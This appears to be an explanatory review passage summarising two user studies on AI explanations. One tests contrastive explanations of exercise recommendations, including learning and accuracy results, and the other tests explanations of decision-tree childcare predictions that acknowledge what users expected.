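Most explanations list the reasons for the AI's choice, including those the user already knows. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, compared such explanations with contrastive ones, which address why the AI's choice is better than the one a person would probably make. The task was to pick the best exercise for an invented character. A simple model scores each option:

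score = w · g(character, exercise)

Here g measures how well the exercise fits the character's fitness, goals and preferences, and w sets how much each kind of fit counts. The researchers learned one set of weights from an expert in human movement and another from laypeople's choices. The laypeople's weights predict the likely human choice. The expert's weights then show where the two options differ:

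difference = w_expert ∘ g(AI's choice) − w_expert ∘ g(likely human choice)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, so the result has one number for each kind of fit. For example, Natalie is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes exercising indoors. The AI suggests pilates, but many people would choose resistance training. With made-up scores, the comparison might be:

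| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle building | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The explanation includes the reason pilates is better for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle, which it also includes. It leaves out the indoor setting because that makes no difference. This is a form of feature attribution that uses the likely human choice as the baseline. GPT-4, a language model, turned the differences into sentences.

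In the experiment, 628 people chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with one of five kinds of help, and then for five more without help. The simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14. The researchers adjusted the scores below for how well people did on the first five.

| Help with the 14 characters | Right with this help | Right alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
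| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, once made | 57% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the likely choice than from an ordinary explanation, and their accuracy while using the AI did not differ significantly. The gain was modest, at about 0.4 of a question out of five. Every group scored below the 71% they would have reached by copying the AI every time.

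People did not learn significantly more from a contrast with their own choice than from an ordinary explanation, even though the contrast addressed what they really thought. They also felt less competent and less free to decide when the AI criticised a choice they had already made. The evidence that the alternative must be well chosen is weak, because the advantage of the likely choice over a random one was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

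The comparison with people who had no help is less reliable because the researchers removed participants who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI.

Contrastive explanations did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. People who saw them followed 58% of its wrong suggestions, the same share as with ordinary explanations. Across all the groups with AI, people were right only 14% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same characters. These mistakes were particularly hard to catch because Buçinca and colleagues had the AI suggest the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose. The contrastive explanation compared that exercise with an even less suitable one, so on those four characters it supported a popular misconception. The final test doesn't measure how much false knowledge people took from this, because its single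 score combines everything they learned.

People's sense of their own competence was not correlated with how much they had learned, so asking users whether an AI is teaching them something is a poor test. The contrast with the likely choice also worked better for people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, who got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. These results come from crowd workers tested within one session, and nobody yet knows whether the learning lasts.

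### Starting from what the user expects

The expected answer can also come from the data. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, explained a model that predicts whether a childcare centre will accept a child. In one case, the family already had good childcare, but the model predicted a priority place. Their explanation first acknowledged that this was odd, since children with good childcare are more likely to go on the waiting list than to get priority (54% compared with 11%). They then explained that when the parents' work is challenging and the child's health is average, these children are almost certain to get priority.

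This wording keeps the general rule and describes an exception to it, which might discourage people from revising more than they need to, though nobody has tested that. In the user study, people rated these explanations at least as highly as ones that only traced the model's steps, and valued them most when they had expected a different outcome.

The ratings covered whether an explanation was complete, helped people understand the AI's reasoning, and made them want to act on the prediction. They did not measure learning or accuracy. An explanation that starts by acknowledging the user's doubts could be unusually persuasive even when the prediction is wrong.
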